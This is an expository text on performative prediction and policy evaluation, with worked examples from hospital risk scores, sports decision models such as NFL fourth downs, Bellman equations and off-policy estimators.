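A model's error after deployment depends both on how well it describes patients and on how predictable its use makes them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by splitting the performative risk, the average loss on the data that a model's own use produces. If $\phi$ stands for the model or practice in place now and $\theta$ for a new model, then

$$PR(\theta)=\underbrace{R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{fit to present data}}+\underbrace{R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))-R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

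where $R(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary learning reduces the first term. *Steering* reduces the second by moving the data to where the model's loss is smaller.

At the hospital that withheld treatment, the score had an average squared error of 0.064 before doctors acted on it and 0.054 afterwards. Its fit to the earlier data was the same, so the whole improvement came from steering. A more pessimistic score that put the 100 patients at 95% would have fitted the earlier data worse, with an error of 0.070. But if doctors had responded the same way, its error would have fallen to 0.048, and it would have looked like the better model.

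As with the students' pass rates earlier, outcomes become easier to predict as their probability moves away from 50%. If a proportion $p$ of a group dies and the forecast is exactly right, the average squared error is $p(1-p)$. Suppose the hospital could also give the 100 high-risk patients a better treatment that reduced their deaths to 50:

| Care for the 100 patients | Deaths | Squared error of a perfect forecast |
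|---|---|---|
| Better treatment | 50 | 0.250 |
| Usual treatment | 70 | 0.210 |
| No treatment | 95 | 0.048 |

A forecaster paid for accuracy would earn the most if the patients went untreated. A company could encourage the same outcome without intending to, by trying several versions of a score at different hospitals and keeping the one with the lowest error on current patients. This selection would favour versions that lead doctors to give up on treatment.

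Steering can also be good for patients. At the drug hospital, the average squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.061 because fewer patients died, even though the AUC got worse. Squared error is lower when outcomes are more certain, whether the likely outcome is survival or death.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the model

A hospital should instead check whether patients do better when doctors use the score than when they do not. At the drug hospital, 55 patients died with the score and 85 without it. At the hospital that withheld treatment, 140 died with the score and 115 without it. This comparison does not use the forecasts, and it gives the right answer in both cases.

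Accuracy is still a good test where forecasts do not affect outcomes, as with the weather. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing whether forecasts affect outcomes by assigning them at random and comparing the results. By their formula, detecting a difference between death rates of 40% and 10% requires at least 16 patients per group, while detecting a difference between 40% and 38% requires about 4,600. Even with groups of these sizes, the test would miss the difference about half the time. Giving patients random forecasts would often be unethical, and a difference in outcomes would not by itself show that using the real forecasts helps.

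Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a score can also mislead. Deaths may fall because of a new drug or a change in the mix of patients. An accurate score may also fail to reduce deaths because, as Ansari and colleagues note, doctors may not trust it or may have no effective treatment to offer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients do.

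## Models that make behaviour an explicit function of state

Comparing outcomes with and without a forecast works only if people have tried both. Coaches and governments often want to know what a new policy would do before anyone has followed it. They can build a model in which behaviour is a separate part, then change that part and recalculate the results.

An explicit-behaviour model has three parts that analysts estimate separately: the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the rewards $R(s,a)$, the average points scored immediately when a team takes action $a$ in state $s$. Analysts then calculate $V(s)$ from these parts, whereas a statistical model leaves past behaviour implicit in $V(s)$. Brill and colleagues note that if coaches start following fourth-down advice, analysts can raise the probability of going for it in the policy. They still have to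 decide how far to raise it, because the model does not forecast how many coaches will follow the advice.

### Calculating values from a policy

Romer required each of his position values to agree with the values of whatever followed. The general form of this requirement, for a fixed policy, is the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

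The bracket is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, with the immediate reward written separately. As before, $V(s')$ counts as negative if the other team has the ball. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the weighted average:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\right]$$

If a game has a limited length, an analyst can solve either equation by starting at the end and working backwards, a method called *backward induction*. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (2026) uses it for a player who can choose a style of play before each game of a match. Suppose a cautious style always gives a draw, while a bold style wins 45% of the time and loses 55%. The match lasts two games, and winning it counts as 1, drawing as 0 and losing as −1.

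Before the second game, a player should be cautious if ahead, which is worth 1, and bold if behind, which is worth −0.55. Being bold in the first game and then following this rule is worth 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.15. Being bold in both games is worth −0.10 and being cautious in both is worth 0, so the weaker player gains only by letting the choice depend on the score.

*Policy iteration* also works for games without a fixed length. It starts with any policy and calculates that policy's values from the first equation. It then switches to the highest-value action in every state and recalculates the values for the new policy. By the policy improvement theorem, no round makes the policy worse. If there are finitely many policies, it eventually stops at a policy that satisfies the second equation.

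Ordinary fourth-down advice is the first round of policy iteration. A second round would correct the outdated advice in the earlier example of a safe action and a risky one. Retraining a statistical model on new seasons also updates the values, but that takes years of real games.

When there are too many states for an exact solution, analysts can simulate. A program draws an action from $\pi$, adds the reward, draws the next state from $P$, and repeats these steps until the game ends. The average total reward over many simulated games estimates the value of the starting state. With 10,000 games for each of two options, the estimated difference in win probability has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, more than half the Patriots' margin of 1.1 points. Simulating more games reduces this error, but not any errors in $P$ or $R$.

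### Dynamic programmes for football

After a touchdown, an NFL team can kick for one extra point or run a play from the 2-yard line for two. *Refining the Point(s)-After-Touchdown Decision* (Sackrowitz, 2000) uses backward induction to work out which is better. Most coaches had tables based only on the score, but the best choice also depends on how many possessions remain.

Let $W(d)$ be a team's chance of winning when it leads by $d$ points and the opponent is about to take over. If its touchdown has just brought the lead to $d$, its options are worth

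$$\text{kick: } 0.98\,W(d+1)+0.02\,W(d),\qquad \text{two-point try: } 0.39\,W(d+2)+0.61\,W(d)$$

The numbers are the league's success rates in 1998. The two-point try is better only if two points would raise the chance of winning at least 2.5 times as much as one point. To find $W$, Sackrowitz assumed that each possession produces a touchdown 20% of the time, a field goal 12% of the time and nothing otherwise. Each result leads to a position with one fewer possession left, whose value has already been calculated.

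In the 2000 Super Bowl, the Tennessee Titans scored a touchdown that left them ten points behind with about six possessions left. They tried for two points and failed. According to Sackrowitz's table, they should have kicked, although going for two is right with the same score near the end of a game.

The method also supports a plan that teams rarely used. Suppose a team is 14 points behind late in a game and will score the only two remaining touchdowns. If kicks always succeed, two kicks lead to overtime and a 50% chance of winning. Suppose the team instead goes for two after the first touchdown. If that works, a kick after the second touchdown wins the game. If it fails, a second two-point try can still force overtime. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of winning is

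$$p+\tfrac12\,p(1-p)$$

which exceeds 50% when $p$ is above 38.2%. At the 39% of 1998 it is 51%, and at the 43% of 1997 it is 55%. A statistical model would have had few results from teams that tried this plan, but the calculation needs only the success rate of two-point tries.

Sackrowitz's model represents only conversion decisions explicitly. All other behaviour, including fourth-down decisions, is implicit in the 20% and 12% scoring rates. A team that starts going for it on fourth down more often will probably score more touchdowns and fewer field goals, so the tables would need new rates. The rates also stay the same whatever the score, though a team that needs a touchdown late in a game will not settle for a field goal.

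Patek and Bertsekas, in *Play Selection in American Football*, modelled each play of a drive as an explicit choice between a run, a pass, a punt and a field goal. The down, the distance to the goal line and the yards needed for a first down defined 15,250 states. Starting from a policy of always running, policy iteration found the best policy in six rounds and took about two and a half minutes on a 1990s computer.

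Patek and Bertsekas found that the best policy from a team's own 20-yard line was worth −0.94 points, counting the opponent's expected points on its next drive. The best of 1,296 policies based on conventional football wisdom, such as passing on first down, was worth −1.26 points. The gain of 0.32 points per drive applies only to their simplified game. The model fixed the value of giving the opponent the ball at each spot, so it left out any change in how the opponent would use possession.

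A more detailed model is harder to solve exactly. Tracking the last two minutes in ten-second steps would have raised the number of states to 183,000, so Patek and Bertsekas also tried estimating each policy's values with a small neural network trained on simulated drives. The best policy they found this way was worth −0.954 points, almost as good as the exact solution. However, the method did not settle on one policy, and some rounds made the policy worse.

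### Simulating policies in basketball, soccer and football

Sandholtz and Bornn built a basketball simulator from tracking data on 155,656 plays in the 2015–16 season. The state records who has the ball, which of six areas of the court he is in, and whether a defender is close enough to contest a shot. They fitted three parts:

| Part | What it gives |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The chance that the player with the ball shoots |
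| $P$ | If he does not shoot, the chance of each next state or of losing the ball |
| $R$ | The average points from a shot by that player in that state |

A team must shoot within 24 seconds, so the model let $\pi$ and $P$ change every three seconds. $P$ alone needed more than 260,000 numbers for one team. Many players had few records in a given state, so it moved their estimates towards those of similar players.

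Sandholtz and Bornn simulated 300 seasons for the Cleveland Cavaliers under the team's actual policy and 300 under each altered one. Each simulated season used a different plausible set of estimates of $\pi$, $P$ and $R$, so the spread of results also reflected uncertainty about them.

One test cut contested mid-range shots by 70% and doubled players' tendency to take three-point shots. Average points per play rose from 0.923 to 0.973. A milder change, which cut contested mid-range shots by 20% when more than ten seconds remained, made no practical difference because few plays ended that way. In another test, the Cavaliers' guard Kyrie Irving almost stopped passing to their star, LeBron James. Irving took 18% more shots and James 13% fewer, but the team's scoring barely changed.

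The gain from taking more three-point shots depends on those shots staying as good as before. If half of all plays ended in a three-point shot under the new policy, a fall of 0.10 points in the average value of those shots would cancel the gain. The Raptors' average barely fell when they took more of these shots, but doubling them is a much larger change. Sandholtz and Bornn say that the results are more credible for small changes, and present the simulator as a way to explore policies rather than to find the best one.

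*Leaving Goals on the Pitch* (Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues, 2021) allows for a decline in shot quality. It models 17 English soccer teams over two seasons, dividing the attacking half of the field into 374 zones and treating the other half as a single zone. In each zone, a player either shoots or tries to move the ball to another zone.

They calculated the effects of a new policy exactly instead of simulating them. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that the ball moves from zone $i$ to zone $j$ under the policy. The average number of visits to each zone before a possession ends is then

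$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\dots=(I-Q)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the starting zone counts as the first visit, and each further term adds the visits after one more move. Multiplying the visits to a zone by the chance of a shot there and by the chance that the shot scores gives the expected goals from that zone.

When a team shot more often, Van Roy and colleagues gave the additional shots a lower chance of scoring, based on the below-average shots from the same zone. Most teams still gained from more long-distance shots. Shooting 10% more often from the best long-distance zones added about half a goal per season, and 20% more added about one.

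These gains are small compared with the model's errors. Its estimates of goals scored under the teams' actual policies were off by 11% on average, or about six goals per season. Some of that error should cancel when the model compares two policies for the same team. But we can't confirm this by testing the model on actual policies, because those tests include no results from the new policy.

*NFLSimulatoR*, a free program that Williams, Palmquist and Elmore (2021), in *Simulation-Based Decision Making in the NFL using NFL SimulatoR*, introduced, does not fit equations for $P$. It draws a real past play from a similar situation, updates the state and draws again. Williams and colleagues used it to simulate 10,000 drives from a team's own 25-yard line under each of five fourth-down rules:

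| Rule on fourth down | Drives with a field goal | Drives with a touchdown | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go for it | 0% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Go for it with less than about five yards to go | 11% | 27% | 2.24 |
| Follow an expected-points model | 28% | 19% | 2.19 |
| Never go for it | 33% | 15% | 2.03 |
| Do what teams did | 15% | 22% | 1.96 |

Always going for it ranks first partly because the simulation stops at the end of the drive, so it doesn't count the field position lost on a failed try. Banning such attempts raises the simulated share of drives with a field goal by 18 percentage points, more than a ban alone could. Even in the record 2025 season, teams went for it on at most about one drive in seven, so a ban could change at most about 14% of drives. Some of the increase must come from how the program draws plays. Williams and colleagues caution that the simulations do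 not show what a rule would cause.

### When changing the policy also changes the transitions

All these models replace $\pi$ while keeping $P$ and $R$ largely the same. That is right only if $P$ and $R$ are *policy-invariant*, meaning that they don't change when the policy does. This assumption fails if opponents adapt or if the extra shots are worse than the old ones. It can also fail without either of these, if people based their choices on something the state leaves out, as coaches did with the strength of their offences.

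Let $u$ be a fact that players can see but the model does not include. The fitted transition probabilities are then averages over $u$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,\Pr(u\mid s,a)$$

Here $\Pr(u\mid s,a)$ is how often $u$ was present when people chose action $a$ in state $s$. It depends on the past policy, so changing the policy changes the average of $P(s'\mid s,a,u)$ over $u$, even if each of these probabilities stays fixed.

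Suppose a soccer player is unmarked on 20% of his touches in a certain zone. He scores on 10% of shots when unmarked and would score on 2% when marked. A pass leads to a goal 3% of the time in either case. In the past he has shot only when unmarked, so in the records, 10% of his shots and 3% of his passes led to goals.

An explicit-behaviour model can reproduce the past perfectly and still give bad advice. A model that includes only the zone correctly calculates that 4.4% of the player's touches led to goals (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3%). It also recommends shooting every time and forecasts that 10% of touches would then lead to goals. Following that advice would lower the rate to 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%).

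Van Roy and colleagues report a similar pattern in real data. Seven players known for long shots scored on 6.5% of them, but their teams scored only 2.1% of the time when they had the ball in the same area and did not shoot. The players probably shot when they had room, and a state that contains only the ball's location leaves that out.

Adding marking to the state would fix the invented example, and Sandholtz and Bornn's basketball states do include whether a defender is close. But each added fact divides the data among more states. Sandholtz and colleagues left the score and the time remaining out of their football states partly for this reason, even though coaches respond to both.

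Darts comes close to satisfying the assumption, because an opponent cannot affect where a dart lands. The opponent's score matters only because it can make a risky throw more worthwhile. *Play Like the Pros?* (2020) compared players' best strategies with ones that ignore the opponent's score. In a close match-up between the professionals Dave Chisnall and Rob Cross, Chisnall won 64.9% of the games he started when both played their best strategies. Ignoring Cross's score lowered this to 64.5%, which turned Chisnall's slight advantage into a slight disadvantage.

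### Adding the opponent's policy

If opponents react, an analyst can add their policy to the model. Let $b$ be the opponent's action and $\sigma(b\mid s)$ the opponent's policy. The old transition probabilities are averages over what the opponent did:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

They change when $\sigma$ changes, but $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ may not. In the invented run-pass game, the average gain from a pass depended on what the defence expected, but the gain from a pass against a defence that expected a run stayed at nine yards.

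When one side's gain is the other's loss, an extension of the Bellman equation gives the equilibrium values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this extension, as *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) explains. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, it is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}\sum_{a,b}\pi(a\mid s)\,\sigma(b\mid s)\left[R(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\right]$$

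Each state becomes a small game like the run-pass example, with later values included in its payoffs. Sackrowitz's model is a simpler case. It assumes both teams make their best conversion choices, but they take turns, so neither has to guess what the other is about to do.

*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) calculates approximate equilibrium policies for a simulated play with 11 players on each side. It checks them by measuring *exploitability*, which is how much a side could gain by responding perfectly to the other's policy. When either side switched to its best response, the players' movements changed little, which suggests the policies were close to equilibrium.

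Modelling how opponents respond requires additional data. Records of plays usually show what the offence did, but not how the defence prepared. Even one side's action can be hard to observe. Van Roy and colleagues had to predict where failed passes were meant to go, because the data only showed where they ended. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) avoided that problem by having college players state their targets before serving. The stated targets were riskier than the optimal ones, but the serves were centred closer to the optimal targets. Including the returning player's response would also require data on where that player stood.

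An equilibrium forecast also assumes that both sides play optimally, and the evidence from professional tennis is mixed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates were very close to equilibrium predictions and women's somewhat less close, while higher-ranked players came closer than others. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, rejected the equilibrium condition that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning a service game. They used dynamic programming to find better strategies, which significantly raised the chance of winning for most elite servers. These strategies were calculated with the returner's policy held fixed, so the gains could shrink once returners noticed the change.

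In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium advice is safer than the forecast that comes with it. If the payoffs are right, the equilibrium policy guarantees at least the equilibrium value, however the opponent plays. But it can miss large gains against opponents who do not adapt, as in the run-pass game. The guarantee does not carry over to economic policy, where the government and the public partly share interests. Games with partly shared interests can also have several equilibria, and the equations do not determine which one people will reach.

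### The case for fitting values directly

Explicit-behaviour models have more parts that can go wrong than statistical models, which need only the situation and the final result. Brill and colleagues list several difficulties for football. Analysts have to encode the sport's complicated rules and estimate how each play changes the ball's position, the score, the clock and the timeouts. A pass often gains nothing, sometimes scores, and otherwise can gain almost any distance, so a simple curve does not fit. Coaches also choose plays that suit their own players, so the recorded results do not describe an average team. The data used in statistical models can also be unrepresentative.

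Small errors in transition probabilities can grow when a calculation uses them repeatedly. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of gaining each new first down, but the model estimates it at 72%. The model overstates the chance of one first down by about 3% and the chance of five in a row by about 15% (19.3% instead of 16.8%). A model fitted directly to the results of long drives would not accumulate error in this way.

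Explicit-behaviour models make better use of limited data because they learn from the result of each play, not only of each game. Some analysts therefore believe that their private simulators are more accurate than statistical models. But Brill and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty could be just as large once errors in $P$ carry through the simulation. They call for a public study because the existing simulators are proprietary.

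Economics offers some evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and flexibility. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested predictions of how people value lotteries, comparing economic models based on theories of risk with two flexible machine-learning methods that used no such theory. The machine-learning methods predicted better within a single data set, but the economic models were more reliable on new ones. A 2025 review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that this advantage appeared when the new data involved different lotteries. It also reports that models built from explicit assumptions about behaviour gave better advice on cash-transfer programmes in new settings. More evidence is needed, according to the review, to show how general these results are.

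These studies suggest that a statistical model is often better for forecasting while behaviour stays the same. An explicit theory can help when conditions change, but only if it describes something that remains stable.

### Testing whether deep parameters are stable

After Lucas's critique, many economists tried to build models from *deep parameters*. These describe people's preferences and constraints, and should not change with government policy. In these models, households and firms form expectations about future policy, so an analyst can change the central bank's policy and recalculate everyone's behaviour.

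Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether such models stayed stable when policy changed. They used US data from 1966 to 1997, which included the Federal Reserve's change in operating procedures in October 1979. Each model had one equation for inflation, one for output and one for how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. In the two forward-looking models, inflation and output depended on what people expected next. One of these also allowed outside shocks to last for several quarters. In a backward-looking model, inflation and output depended mainly on their own past values.

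Estrella and Fuhrer found that the backward-looking equations, estimated separately, explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. The simple forward-looking equations explained essentially none.

Estrella and Fuhrer then tested whether the inflation and output equations had changed, while allowing the Federal Reserve's policy to change. The table gives *p-values*, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the equations had stayed the same:

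| Model | One change, in 1979 | Changes in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One change at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking with lasting shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The models designed to survive policy changes were therefore less stable than the backward-looking model. But the backward-looking model also failed when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a change, which they placed in 1983.

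The evidence against forward-looking models is also weaker than the smallest p-values make it appear. In the simple version, the significant changes were all in the equations' constants, which set the average levels of inflation and output, and not in the parameters for how people responded. However, the model fitted so badly that a change in those parameters would have been hard to detect. In the version with lasting shocks, correcting for the limited amount of data raised the p-value for a change in 1979 from 0.0015 to 0.11.

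The results do not show that a backward-looking model would give good advice about a new policy. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that economists should test every model, including those built on explicit theories of behaviour, for stability before using it to judge policies. Like Rudebusch, they warn against relying on past stability alone.

### Five changes of behaviour

The table compares a statistical model that has not been refitted, an explicit-behaviour model with the new policy put in, and a model that also solves for the opponent's policy. All three are assumed to have described behaviour accurately before the change.

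| Change in behaviour | Statistical model | Explicit-behaviour model | Equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team goes for it more often, and opponents do not adapt | Values out of date, but advice still improves on the old policy | Values and advice right | Advice safe, but may miss gains from opponents' mistakes |
| Every team goes for it more often, and success rates stay the same | Values out of date, but advice probably still right in most cases | Right if the analyst changes both teams' policies | Right if all teams now play optimally |
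| A team takes more shots, including worse ones | Overstates the value of the extra shots | Overstates it too, unless shot quality falls with use | Overstates it too, unless shot quality falls with use |
| Defences prepare for a new mix of plays | Overstates the gain and may recommend too large a change | Makes the same mistake | Right if the payoffs are right and defences respond optimally |
| Coaches begin to act on facts outside the state | Success rates and values out of date | Success rates wrong even with the new policy put in | Success rates wrong even if it solves for both policies |

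## Estimating the effect of new advice from records and experiments

To judge new advice, an analyst needs the success rate for the chances that teams would take under the new policy, not only for those they took in the past. In *off-policy evaluation*, the analyst tries to estimate the rate under the new policy from data collected under another policy. In an experiment, the analyst measures it by trying the new policy, or part of it.

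### Reweighting past decisions

In the invented table of 200 fourth downs, strong offences went for it on 80% of their chances and weak ones on 20%. The recorded success rate was 56%, although it would have been 50% if every team had gone for it every time. An analyst who knows which offences were strong can correct this by letting each attempt stand for all the chances like it. An attempt by a strong offence stands for 1/0.8, or 1.25 chances, and an attempt by a weak one stands for 1/0.2, or 5:

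$$\frac{48/0.8+8/0.2}{200}=\frac{60+40}{200}=50\%$$

This is *importance weighting*. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the general formula for single decisions. With $\pi$ for the past policy, $\pi'$ for the new one and $r_i$ for the result of decision $i$, it is

$$\hat V(\pi')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

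Each weight is how often the new policy would take the recorded action divided by how often coaches took it in the same situation. Kicks get a weight of zero in the example because the new policy never kicks. Weighting can also estimate the success rate for the chances that coaches declined. Strong offences declined 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 chances for every one they took, and weak offences declined 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying each group's recorded successes by its ratio gives 48 × 0.25 + 8 × 4, or an estimated 44 successes in 100 declined chances.

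The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 20 attempts by weak offences now count for half the total. A standard measure is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 100 attempts are worth about 64 equally weighted ones for the 50% estimate and only 31 for the 44% estimate.

Website operators often know the past policy exactly, because a program chose which advertisement to show and can record the probability. Nobody records a coach's probability of going for it, so football analysts have to estimate that probability. If their records did not show which offences were strong, they would estimate 50% for every offence, and the formula would return the misleading 56%.

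### Combining weights with a forecast of results

The alternative to weighting is to fit a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the result of each action and average its forecasts over the new policy's choices. A *doubly robust* estimator starts from those forecasts and uses weights only to correct their errors:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a)+\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

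Suppose the model forecasts a 56% chance of success for every offence. Strong offences then had 3.2 more successes than forecast, and weak ones had 3.2 fewer. After weighting, these errors become +4 and −16, which add up to −12 successes in 200 chances. The correction is therefore −6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 56% to the correct 50%.

Now suppose the forecasts are right, at 60% and 40%, but the analyst wrongly thinks all coaches went for it half the time. The forecast errors add up to zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate, which is again 50%. If both the forecasts and the weights are wrong, the estimate is 56%.

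*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that the remaining bias is the average product of two errors, one in the model's predicted outcomes and one in the estimated probabilities of the past decisions, so it is small when either error is small. The paper tests the method on nine classification data sets, hiding most of the answers so that each estimate could be compared with the truth. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were both right on average, and the doubly robust ones varied less, while estimates from the model alone were much further off.

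That test used known probabilities. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) replaced known probabilities with estimated ones in a benchmark on choosing whom to treat with a limited budget. Plain weighting failed in 6.3% of the settings with known probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, while results for doubly robust estimates barely changed. Real records could be harder to work with, because Li simulated the past policy and kept its probabilities at or above 2%.

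The winner's curse also arises if analysts evaluate a policy on the data they used to choose it. Li found that choosing a policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced this bias by 58% to 92%. An estimate made this way describes the method of choosing policies, which differs slightly from the single policy an organisation would get by using all its data.

### Choices nobody made and long series of decisions

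Weighting needs *overlap*. Wherever the new policy might take an action, the past policy must have taken it at least sometimes:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a\mid s)>0$$

If weak offences had never gone for it, their weight would be 1/0. A fitted model would still produce a number for them, but only under the assumption that they resemble the offences that went for it.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients to recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no equally sick patients who went untreated, so the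 program rated a nearly untried option above one with known poor results.

Overlap is harder to achieve over a series of decisions, because the weight for a whole history is the product of the weights for its steps. If the past policy picked the recommended action half the time, only one history in 1,024 follows the advice through ten decisions, and that history gets a weight of 1,024. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the squared error can grow in proportion to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions.

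The sepsis program chose among 25 combinations of treatments every four hours, for an average of 13 decisions per patient. If doctors had independently agreed with it 70% of the time at each step, about 1% of average-length histories would match its choices throughout. That is fewer than 40 of the roughly 3,900 patients that Gottesman and colleagues kept for testing. Some of their weighted estimates varied by many times the whole range of possible values. The estimate from a fitted model was far steadier, but it was higher than the value would be if every patient survived a stay of ordinary length, whereas 21% actually died.

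Advice that changes only a few decisions is easier to evaluate, because the old and new probabilities cancel wherever the policy stays the same. Guo and colleagues show that the error then depends on the length of the changed parts. A new fourth-down policy leaves most plays unchanged, but games that match it can still be scarce in the records. If coaches kick 85% of the time on fourth downs where the advice is to go for it, only about one in 300 games with three such fourth downs would follow the advice on all three.

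*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids these products by weighting states instead of whole histories. Each state's weight reflects how much more often the new policy would visit it than the old one did. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that if the state is complete and the same transition probabilities apply throughout, analysts can evaluate a very different policy even from one long record. If these probabilities change over time, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the old one.

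When the records leave out relevant facts, even the best method of estimating a new policy's value from them can need far more data than an experiment would. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a worst case in which the past policy took every action at least a sixth of the time. The new policy repeats one action, and only an unbroken run of that action reveals the policy's value. For 90% reliability, the best possible method needs 43 past records when each has 4 steps and 143,982 when each has 24. Trying the new policy seven times would be enough in either case.

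### A forecast for each possible action

An ordinary risk score mixes the results of different actions in whatever proportions people used to choose them. At the invented drug hospital, high-risk patients had a 40% chance of dying without the drug and 10% with it. If doctors treated a proportion $t$ of them, a score fitted to the records would give

$$0.40(1-t)+0.10t$$

which is out of date as soon as $t$ changes. *Prediction under intervention* instead gives both numbers, 40% and 10%, which remain correct whatever doctors decide. They also show how much the drug helps, which a single risk does not.

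*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) argues that such forecasts are also better for settling disagreements about policy. In its example, officials have a limited number of job-training places. Some want to help the people most likely to stay unemployed, while others think this would waste places on people who cannot benefit. A forecast of long-term unemployment cannot settle this because it does not show what training would change. Zezulka and Genin had found in Swiss records that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses but stood to benefit most from them. Giving those workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women without raising average long-term unemployment, so the two sides had less to disagree about than they thought.

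*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) sets out three assumptions on which these forecasts rest. The first is that each action is well defined and the recorded result is the one that action produces. The second is overlap, which means that every action has some chance of being chosen in each kind of case the records describe. The third is that, once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts, nothing else affects both the choice and the result.

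The third assumption cannot be checked from the records. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) simulated its failure by making past treatment depend increasingly on a hidden cause. The calibration error of a score fitted with importance weights rose from 0.06 to 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a score that used full information.

Analysts can instead calculate how far off their estimate could be if a hidden cause had a given strength. In the football table, the odds of going for it look even when team strength is left out, but they were actually 4 to 1 for strong offences and 1 to 4 for weak ones. An analyst who allows for odds that are wrong by a factor of up to four lets each attempt stand for between 1.25 and 5 chances. Since the 100 attempts must together stand for 200 chances, the success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 73%. That range includes the true rate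 of 50%, but it also includes rates below the 48% needed to justify going for it, so the analyst still can't tell whether to advise it.

*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) used this kind of allowance to choose treatments in a simulation with a hidden cause. Policies chosen without the allowance exceeded their limit on harm from treatment. Allowing the odds to be wrong by a factor of two kept the policies within that limit, but fewer patients recovered.

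Sometimes a cause is recorded in the training data but unavailable when someone needs the forecast. For example, the NFL's tracking data include the exact distance on fourth and 1, while a fan's app may have only whole yards. The app's forecast should average over the exact distances of all fourth-and-1s, not only those where teams went for it. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, 2026) gives a way to calculate ranges for such forecasts.

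Repeated forecasts can count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of heart disease without blood-pressure drugs and 15% with them. After a year on the drugs, the patient's blood pressure is lower, so a model that uses the new reading gives a risk of 15%. If the doctor then applies the drugs' one-quarter reduction again, the estimate falls to about 11%. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) avoids this error by using the blood pressure the patient would have had without treatment.

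### Using the published forecast as an input

Some forecasts change outcomes directly, without a recorded treatment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes using a second model to predict the outcome from a person's features $x$ and the published forecast $\hat y$. If this model correctly separates the effect of $\hat y$ from that of $x$, an organisation can use it to predict how a new forecasting model's forecasts would affect outcomes before publishing them.

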